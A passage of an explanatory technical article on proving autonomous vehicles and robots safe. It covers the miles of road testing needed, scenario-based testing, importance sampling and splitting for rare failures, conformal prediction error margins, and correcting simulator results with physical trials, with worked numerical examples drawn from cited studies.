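In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to road tests of driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the no-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. In their example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

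That is the best case, since even a good fleet will have some fatal crashes. The table also gives the miles for two harder tasks, and for injuries and crashes.

| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
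| Show that a fleet 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the test an 80% chance of success. For deaths, about 5 billion miles would give it a 50% chance. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show by test driving alone that their cars are safe enough before the public uses them. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Much larger fleets now carry passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars is out of date. A post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the arithmetic but points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

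But a fleet of that size is already in public use, so its record comes too late to help decide whether to release the first cars. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate per mile, while companies change the software and the cars move into new cities. The human rate that the cars have to beat changes too, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Testing by miles or by scenarios

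Most miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to test situations likely to cause trouble, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity such tests would have to estimate as the probability of failure per scenario. This is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random according to how often each type occurs in real use. A tester calculates it by multiplying the failure rate in each type of scenario by that type's share of all scenarios and adding up the results.

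Suppose a car meets three types of scenario:

| Type of scenario | Share in use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 9% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |
| Roadworks | 1% | 0.2% | 0.0020% |

The probability of failure per scenario is 0.0038%. A tester who ran equal numbers of each type and pooled the results would get 0.07%, which is 18 times too high. If roadworks made up 3% of scenarios instead of 1%, and following made up two percentage points less, the true figure would double without any change to the car. Testers therefore can't calculate a failure rate from a list of passed scenarios, however long, without data on how often each type occurs in real traffic.

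Testers can also use scenario tests to find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues show that whether this works better than random driving depends on where the fault is. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 runs equally among 100 types of scenario. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 2% of the cases of one type. The 100 runs of that type have an 87% chance of revealing it.

If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from it include only about ten of that type and have an 18% chance of revealing the fault. If the type makes up 10%, they include about 1,000 and are almost certain to reveal the fault. The scenario test still has a 13% chance of missing it, although the fault is then 100 times as dangerous as in the 0.1% case.

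The number of faults found is a poor measure of how much safer a car has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

### Making rare crashes common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in a simulation and then corrects the failure-rate estimate to account for the change. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution and weights each run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one.

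Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one scenario in 10,000, and the car under test then crashes 1% of the time, so its crash rate is one in a million. Measuring this rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, or about 96 million ordinary runs. If the tester instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs, one run in 200 ends in a crash. Hard braking is now 5,000 times as common as in ordinary runs, so each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. The weighted average is still one in a million, but the tester needs only about 19,000 runs.

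The saving depends on knowing which events to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes in one scenario in a million for an unrelated reason, such as a reflection that blinds its camera. Only about 9,500 of the runs have no hard braking, so the test has about a 1% chance of including such a crash. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and testers won't be able to tell from the results that it is wrong.

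Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, found much larger errors. They simulated a car that had to change lanes around an obstacle on a motorway, with random errors in its perception of other vehicles. The car broke a safe-distance rule in 0.91% of 100,000 ordinary runs. An importance sampler that made the car miss half of all obstacles gave an average estimate of 0.0000014%, about 650,000 times too low. The altered distribution was so unlike the original that a few runs with large weights dominated the result. A sampler that used a neural network to learn which errors to make more common still gave an estimate more than 1,000 times too low.

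Their own method, adaptive multilevel splitting, approaches the failure in small steps:

1. It makes 250 ordinary runs and ranks them by how close the car came to breaking the rule.
2. It discards the safest 25 and replaces them with copies of riskier runs. Each copy starts from the moment when the original became riskier than the discarded runs, and continues with new random errors.
3. It repeats this until the remaining runs are bad enough to break the rule.

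Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the program multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9 each time. About 45 rounds bring it down to 0.9%. For the safe-distance rule, the average estimate was 0.88%, close to the correct value. The method did worse on the rarest violation, driving faster than the traffic to the left. Its average estimate was 0.035%, compared with 0.0048% from the long simulation, and the estimates varied widely between repetitions.

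Researchers also use importance sampling for rare outputs of language models, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

None of these methods checks the distribution it starts from. In the hard-braking example, the figure of one in 10,000 comes from a model of traffic. If drivers actually brake that hard in one scenario in 2,000, the true crash rate is five in a million, but the test will still give one in a million with the same narrow interval. More runs don't correct errors in the simulator, as with Interfuser in CARLA. Innes and Ramamoorthy say their estimates assume an accurate simulator, and the other vehicles in their simulation moved the same way every time.

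The driving test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) relies on a traffic model in this way. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, the software multiplies how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes the highest-scoring manoeuvres more common in the test and weights the results to correct for this. The frequencies come from a model of natural driving, and the crash probabilities come from a model of human drivers that stands in for the car under test. A manoeuvre that human drivers handle easily but the car's software handles badly may therefore remain rare in the test.

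An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the simulated traffic has realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the model accurately describes how people drive among other human drivers, but weaker evidence about how they will drive among driverless cars.

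## Setting error margins from calibration data

Conformal prediction is narrower than the methods described so far because it bounds the errors of a predictor, not the failures of a whole agent.

### From sorted errors to a margin

In split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, engineers train the predictor on one part of their data and use the rest, the calibration set, only to measure the predictor's errors. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on the data it learned from than on new data, so a margin based on training errors would be too small.

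Suppose the engineers have K calibration cases and accept a probability δ that a new error will exceed the margin. Lindemann and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the predictor on each calibration case and score the result. The score can simply be the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
2. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

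With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the engineers expect at least 90% of new predictions to be within 0.8 metres of the truth.

To see why, imagine sorting the new case's error together with the 99 old ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. The argument holds for any predictor, but a poor one gets a wide margin.

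A small δ requires a lot of data. The position in step 3 can't be beyond the end of the list, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. For δ = 0.001 that is 999 cases, and the margin is then the largest of the 999 errors. With fewer cases, only an infinite margin has a guarantee. A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 cases, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the shortage of data that limits direct testing.

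### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a set that happens to contain few difficult cases gives a margin that is too small for every later prediction.

A margin's coverage is the share of new errors that stay within it. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of sets give a margin with less than 85% coverage. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

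Engineers who want a guarantee for their particular calibration set can choose a larger error from the sorted list, which widens the margin. With 99 calibration cases, a margin set at the 96th smallest error covers at least 90% of new cases, with 99% confidence. The calculation uses the same binomial probabilities as the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### From a margin to a safe path

Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot that had to get within 0.6 units of each of two places but knew their positions only from noisy sensors. The planner subtracted the error margin from 0.6 and aimed to get within the remaining distance of each measured position, so the robot was close enough to the true position whenever the sensor error stayed within the margin. The researchers repeated the calibration 500 times for each size of calibration set. The margins were meant to hold 95% of the time, and they held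 in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

The adjustment goes in the opposite direction when a car must avoid a pedestrian. If the car must stay 1 metre away and the margin is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.8 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position.

A trip involves many predictions, and the error margins must hold for all of them. One solution is to divide the allowed chance of error equally among the time steps. If the car plans 20 steps ahead and the engineers accept a 5% chance that any margin fails, each step gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration cases. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses this approach in a planner for a mobile robot and a self-driving car, and mentions that it may make the margins wider than necessary. The calculation adds up the risks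 as if the failure at each step were separate, but a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is usually far from the predicted position for several steps in a row.

Alternatively, engineers can score each recorded path by its largest error over all the steps. A single margin then covers the whole path, and 19 recorded paths are enough for a 5% limit. But errors usually grow with time, so a margin large enough for the last step is needlessly large for the first. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by a typical size for that step before taking the largest.

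Wide margins can prevent a planner from finding an acceptable path for a robot. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) compares a new planner with an earlier one, using a dataset of 2,610 pedestrian paths. The new planner's prediction regions contained 973 of 1,000 test paths, and the earlier planner's wider regions contained 984. In one example, the earlier planner classified the robot's destination as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, and could find no acceptable path. With the tighter regions, the robot arrived at step 20. Such a guarantee applies only while the planner can find a path that stays clear of every margin. If it can't, the robot needs some other safe action, and stopping isn't always safe, for example for a car on a motorway.

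### Results from robots and recorded driving

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, limited how often a warning system misses a dangerous situation. They calibrated it only on situations that had turned out to be dangerous, such as another car coming too close, using a program's forecast of how close the car would come in each case. The system warns the driver unless the forecast for a new situation looks safer than nearly all those in the calibration set.

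Conformal prediction can limit missed dangers to 5% with about 20 dangerous examples, though Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 to avoid too many false alarms. It needs so few because its guarantee is weaker than that of the no-failure formula, by which detecting 30 dangers out of 30 shows with 95% confidence only that a system misses at most 9.5%. The conformal 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a system calibrated on one set of 30 examples may miss more.

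Luo and colleagues tested the system on two collections of recorded drives, using roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. They took only one vehicle's path from each scene, because paths from the same scene are related. The rate of missed dangers stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1% in one collection.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot picking up objects. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the forecasts with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system gave false alarms at least 90% of the time. A guarantee on misses alone therefore does not show that a warning system is useful.

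The guarantee also allows failures to occur together. This matters little to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in ten years, but many of a company's cars could miss dangers on the same foggy morning. Luo and colleagues concluded that users need not worry much about this, because the miss rate varied little over 100 random divisions of their data. But they had shuffled cases from separate scenes, which would hide any tendency of cars to fail together in the same conditions.

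*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. If someone asks such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold, which Ren and colleagues set using 400 calibration scenarios. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

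In a task with several steps, what the robot does first affects what it sees later, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks and scored each task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. For the guarantee to hold for their own calibration set with 99% confidence, a target of 85% requires calibrating for about 89%.

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
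|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Jobs in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

When the robot never asked for help, it had the correct plan in only 41% of the sorting trials and 62% of the kitchen trials. The method met its 85% guarantee, but that guarantee covers correct plans, not finished jobs. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen jobs, because it can choose the right action and still fail to carry it out. Ren and colleagues say that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out its plans, has a correct description of the objects around it, and gets the right answer from the person it asks.

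An older language model, GPT-3.5, was also tested and tended to favor the fourth and fifth options regardless of their content. Its plans still met the target, at 87%, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms full of chairs. A neural network drew a box around each chair it detected, but the boxes were often too small or in the wrong place. Dixit and colleagues calibrated the network on simulated rooms. For each room, they calculated how much to enlarge the boxes to cover every chair completely from every position the robot might take. This gave a margin of 0.73 metres for a target of 85% safe runs.

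The robot then made one run in each of 30 real arrangements of chairs and was safe in 27 of them (90%). The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate is about 73% to 98%, so the result is consistent with the target, but 30 runs are too few to confirm it. The comparison with a simpler calibration, which averaged the errors over positions instead of taking the worst one, is more informative. The simpler calibration gave a margin of only 0.02 metres, and with that margin the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

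The simpler method failed because a planner doesn't visit positions at random. It steers towards apparent gaps, including those that exist only because the network has missed part of a chair. Calibrating on the error at the worst position in each room protects against this, whatever route the planner takes. It doesn't protect against moving obstacles or rooms unlike the ones used for calibration, and Dixit and colleagues assume there are neither.

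### What an average can hide

Suppose 5% of the pedestrians a car meets are running children. A margin could fail for all of these children and still have 90% coverage if it held for about 95% of other pedestrians. The calculation allows most of the permitted errors to fall on one group.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) measured this effect in models that label images. In the study, conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. Sharma and Dutta calibrated three models on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object.

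Average coverage fell only to about 86%, but for the worst kinds of object it was zero. Between 10% and 12% of the kinds had coverage below 70%. With about 50 sketches of each kind, practically none would fall that low by chance if the true coverage were 90%. Easy images kept the average high. The set contained the right label at least 97% of the time when a model's best guess was correct, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong.

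Calibrating each kind of case separately raised the worst coverage on new photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but it didn't help with sketches. The table shows the results for CLIP, one of the models.

| How Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP for sketches | Average coverage | Worst kind of object | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| On photographs, all kinds together | 86% | 0% | 27 |
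| On photographs, each kind separately | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| On photographs, adjusted using unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 28 |
| On labelled sketches, each kind separately | 91% | 75% | 39 |

The adjustment in the third row restored average coverage to its target but didn't improve coverage for the worst kinds of object, so someone who monitored only the average would conclude that the problem was solved. Asking for 99.9% coverage instead of 90% didn't solve it either, since the worst kind reached only 31%, with an average of 453 labels in each set. The failures were also hard to predict, because the kinds of object that did badly as photographs mostly differed from those that did badly as sketches. Engineers would need labelled sketches to find the kinds that fail.

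These results come from image labelling, and the size of the effect on the road may be quite different. But the guarantee for a pedestrian forecast is also an average, so coverage can be lower for some groups. A manufacturer can check this by reporting coverage separately for children, cyclists, wheelchair users and other groups.

Rare groups make this difficult, because each group needs its own (1 − δ)/δ cases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in plant identification, where a method should work without systematically leaving out rare species or giving users an unmanageable list. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) reports that guaranteeing coverage for every species leads to extremely large prediction sets, and proposes guaranteeing average coverage across species instead, with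 each species counting equally. This gives rare species more influence, but one of them can still have no coverage.

### Correcting for a distribution shift

If the mix of cases has changed but each kind is as difficult as before, engineers can use weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration case by its probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration cases were in rain, but the car will now spend half its time in rain. Each rainy case then counts nine times as much as a dry one. The engineers sort the errors as before and go up the list until the weights add up to the required share of the total, which includes the new case's weight.

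The weighted set contains about as much information as 36 equally weighted cases, because the ten rainy cases carry so much of the weight. The method assumes that the engineers know or can estimate how the mix has changed, and that forecasts in rain are no worse than they were during calibration. Reweighting can't account for conditions missing from the calibration data, such as snow.

*Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses weights to apply old survey data to a later period. It estimates the weights from the characteristics of the people in the later survey, without using their outcomes. Checking the coverage requires outcomes, so the study could check it only for people whose outcomes were on record. Engineers have the same problem with a new city. They can estimate the weights once they know what the traffic looks like, but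 they can't check the margins until the car has made some errors there.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin during use, widening it after each error larger than the margin and narrowing it slightly after each smaller one. For a target miss rate of 10%, the software might lower δ by 0.009 after a miss and raise it by 0.001 otherwise. These changes balance only if one prediction in ten misses, so about 10% miss in the long run, however the environment changes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such margins to build "shields" that block a robot's unsafe actions while it moves among other agents.

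This method needs no assumption about the size or kind of shift, but the software must find out how wrong each prediction was, which takes two seconds for a two-second forecast. In the example, δ starts at 0.1 and would fall below zero, making the margin infinite, only after 12 misses in a row. A pedestrian could be hit before then. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a guarantee about the average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

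Robust conformal prediction widens the margin in advance to allow for any shift up to a stated size. Suppose engineers assume at most 5% of cases will change completely and errors in the rest will grow by at most 0.1 metres. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, they take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th and add 0.1 metres. If they assume 10% of cases could change completely, no finite margin is large enough, however much calibration data they have.

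Rahaman and colleagues try to keep this extra margin small. They assume that how people move depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial paths for any density, and the planner calibrates its margins on paths for the density it currently observes. The artificial paths don't exactly match real ones, so the method adds a robust correction for the difference. In a simulator, their planner stayed safe under several kinds of shift, while a planner calibrated on one fixed dataset had more safety violations. The artificial paths weren't enough in these tests without the correction.

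The guarantee still depends on how large a difference the engineers allow for, which they can estimate for conditions they have data on. But a crowd leaving a football match may move quite differently from a rush-hour crowd of the same density, and a model whose only input is density would generate the wrong paths.

### When pedestrians react to the car

A car's own behaviour can also make its calibration data out of date. Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a slow, cautious car and find that a small margin is enough. With that margin, the planner drives faster and closer to people than it did during the recording. Some of them now hurry, stop or step back, so the forecasts are less accurate and the margin is too small. If the engineers collect new data and widen the margin, the car drives differently again, and the new data no longer apply.

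Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the plan in steps. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe, such as 2 metres. They have the car carry out the resulting plan many times, record how people move, and calculate a new margin from the records. Before using it, they add an allowance for how much people could react to the next plan.

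For example, suppose the records support a margin of 1.2 metres, and a change of 1 metre per second squared in the car's acceleration shifts a pedestrian's path by at most 0.8 metres. If the next plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5, the allowance is 0.4 metres and the next margin is 1.6 metres, still less than the original 2. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also derive conditions under which the margins and plans settle. They demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

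For a failure limit of 10% with 99% confidence, the formula requires more than 230 runs of the same plan in each round. Before the first round, the engineers must also know a safe margin and a limit on how strongly people react.

That limit is the hardest assumption to justify. It requires that a small change in the car's motion cause only a small change in the pedestrian's. But a slightly slower approach may be enough to make someone waiting at the kerb step out, which changes their path by several metres. Engineers could choose a limit high enough to cover this, but the allowance might become so large that the car could hardly change its plan.

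## Testing simulation results against physical trials

Before an agent goes into use, engineers can measure some of the model error by running the same cases in the simulator and in the physical world. If they compare safety verdicts, they learn how often both runs of a case were judged safe. They can also compare trajectories to learn how far apart the two runs were, even when both were safe.

### A simulated pedestrian and a dummy on a track

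In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early direct test of this kind. They used a Lincoln car running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, at a test site in Concord, California. They scanned part of the site with cameras and laser sensors and built a copy of it in a simulator, including the bumps in the road. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and then went on. Three numbers defined each case: how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

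The researchers simulated 1,294 randomly drawn cases. They classed a case as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian at this limit could be almost touching it. About 2% of the cases were unsafe.

The researchers then tested seven cases on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, so the researchers called them marginal. The last two had been safe and had only safe cases around them. In the track tests, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so they did only 23 runs.

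| Case | Simulated clearance (m) | Clearance in each track run (m) | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
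| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs predicted to be safe were safe. The exception was a near miss in the third marginal case, where the clearance was 1.94 metres in the trial but 5.85 metres in the simulation.

That simulated clearance was the second largest of the seven, so a tester who looked only at each case's own result would have ranked this one among the safest. Some of the neighbouring cases were unsafe, which indicated the risk.

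Averages can make the simulator look cautious here too, but safety depends on the worst runs. On average, the car kept about 1.5 metres further from the dummy on the track than in simulation, and it kept further away in 17 of the 23 runs. In the worst run, however, the real clearance was 3.9 metres smaller than the simulated one.

### Why the track runs differed

Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone had to trigger it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also put the car in a slightly different starting position. Other possible causes include simulated laser-sensor data with fewer points than the real sensor produces, and the use of different computers to run Apollo in the car and in the simulation.

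To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated several track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated and real paths still differed. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't properly represent a slight uphill slope. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

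The car was even less consistent on the track, where five runs of one marginal case gave clearances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. When an agent varies this much, testers can't distinguish the simulator's error from chance by comparing one simulated run with one physical run, so they need to repeat each case in both settings.

The researchers also replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to find out what Apollo had done wrong. In four, it seems to have kept switching between giving way and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and in the remaining run it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

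Fremont and colleagues concluded that simulation was good at finding cases worth running on the track, but that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car on its own. The small number of runs would be enough to justify that caution. Fourteen safe runs out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an unsafe rate as high as about 28%. If that rate held across all the cases the simulator classed as safe, the car would be unsafe in more than a quarter of all cases, compared with 2% in simulation. The 28% figure also assumes 15 independent runs of randomly chosen cases, but these runs were repeats of five cases that the researchers had picked.

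### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Newer work uses the paired runs to correct the simulated result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, called SureSim. Suppose a robot averages 0.80 in 2,000 simulated cases, and engineers also run 60 of those cases physically. In these 60, it averages 0.74 in simulation and 0.62 in reality, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.12. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

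If the engineers choose the 60 cases at random, this estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator makes the correction vary more from case to case, which widens the confidence interval.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They tried one control program trained on a single task and another based on π0, a general-purpose robot model. Each analysis used 60 paired results and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations.

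| Control program | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

In the first experiment, the 90% confidence interval narrowed by about 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The last two rows come from the same robot and simulator. Much of the correlation came from the fourth starting position, which was harder both in simulation and in reality. Without that position, the simulator couldn't predict which objects the robot would handle badly. A correlation therefore applies only to the simulator and set of cases used to measure it.

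The guarantee also requires the extra simulated cases to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the extra objects from a simulation library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for fine manipulation, uses the same kind of correction.

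### Why a weak correlation gains little

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the possible saving. With n paired runs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the best corrected estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × the variance of the real results.

As the number of simulations grows without limit, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and the number of physical trials needed falls toward 1 − ρ² times the original number. Simulation can therefore save at most 9% of the trials when the correlation ρ is 0.3, 25% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.9.

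Simulation helps only by accounting for differences in outcome between real cases. Engineers have to measure the remaining variation with physical trials, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

Engineers can sometimes raise the correlation without improving the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. They can't reuse the training pairs in the estimate, so the model helps only if it raises the correlation enough to make up for the lost pairs.

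According to the formula, a correlation of 0.72 could save about half of the trials, but SureSim saved only a little over a quarter. One reason is that SureSim subtracts each simulated score in full, while the formula assumes the scores are given the best possible weight. If real and simulated scores vary equally, subtracting in full helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. SureSim's intervals are also valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from the *Sim2Val* method, which estimates the variance from the data, could contain the true value less often than stated, and that adding simulations could make this worse.

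These methods estimate averages and are much less useful for rare failures. Suppose 300 paired runs all end safely, both in simulation and in reality. The pairs show with 95% confidence only that the simulator misses a real failure in at most 1% of cases. Adding this 1% to the simulated failure rate gives a bound of at least 1%, which is no better than the 1% bound that the 300 physical runs support without a simulator.

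### Choosing between robots

A simulator can be useful for comparing control programs even if its success rates are wrong. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with realistic scenes built from phone scans. It models soft objects as networks of springs, which the researchers fitted to videos of a person handling the objects. They then compared simulated and real success rates for four kinds of control program at different stages of training. The table gives the correlation for each task, along with the results when they left out part of the method or used a simulator built with IsaacLab, a standard tool.

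| Simulator | Packing a soft toy | Threading a rope | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | Not compared | 0.237 | 0.649 |

For the block, the colours of the images mattered far more than the physics, because the wrong colours changed how the robot pushed. Improving the simulated friction would therefore not have fixed the main problem.

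These correlations are between the success rates of whole programs, so they can't go into the formula above, which needs the correlation between individual cases. A simulator can rank ten programs perfectly and still be unable to predict which trials will fail. The correlation would also still be 1 if every simulated success rate were exactly 20 percentage points too high. Zhang and colleagues found that some simulated success rates differed from the real ones, although both followed the same trend during training. They attribute this partly to the small number of trials, 16 to 27 for each version of a program. Ten successes in 20 trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%.

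A result can also fail to carry over from one simulator to another. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports that a robot model succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a benchmark in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. The simulators may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests used different tasks and Kim's company developed the industrial one. Even so, a buyer could not have predicted the industrial result from the benchmark score alone.

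### Putting a number on a simulator's fidelity

Engineers can also check how closely a simulator reproduces the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this, called risk estimation fidelity, in their paper on scenario-based testing. A simulator passes if, with a chosen confidence, its estimate of the failure probability per scenario is within a chosen tolerance of the estimate from real tests.

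In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The two rates may differ by up to 2 percentage points, and the required confidence is 95%. The observed difference is within that limit, but with so few runs the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes the test.

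Running 50,000 simulations then gives a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. Allowing for the 2-point tolerance on each side widens this to between 0.7% and 5.0%, at 90% confidence. The original 500 road tests give about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so in this example the simulations don't narrow the range. A smaller tolerance would help, but the road tests have a standard error of 0.8 points, so certifying a much smaller tolerance requires more road tests.

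The procedure also lets the engineers adjust the simulator and compare it with the same 500 road tests again. A simulator tuned this way may match those tests better than it would match new ones, so the final comparison should use new road tests.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated car and a real one can have matching failure rates but fail in different situations. They also point out that their measure treats errors in both directions alike, although a simulator that misses a real hazard is far more dangerous than one that shows a hazard that doesn't exist.

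### Subtracting the gap from the safety margin

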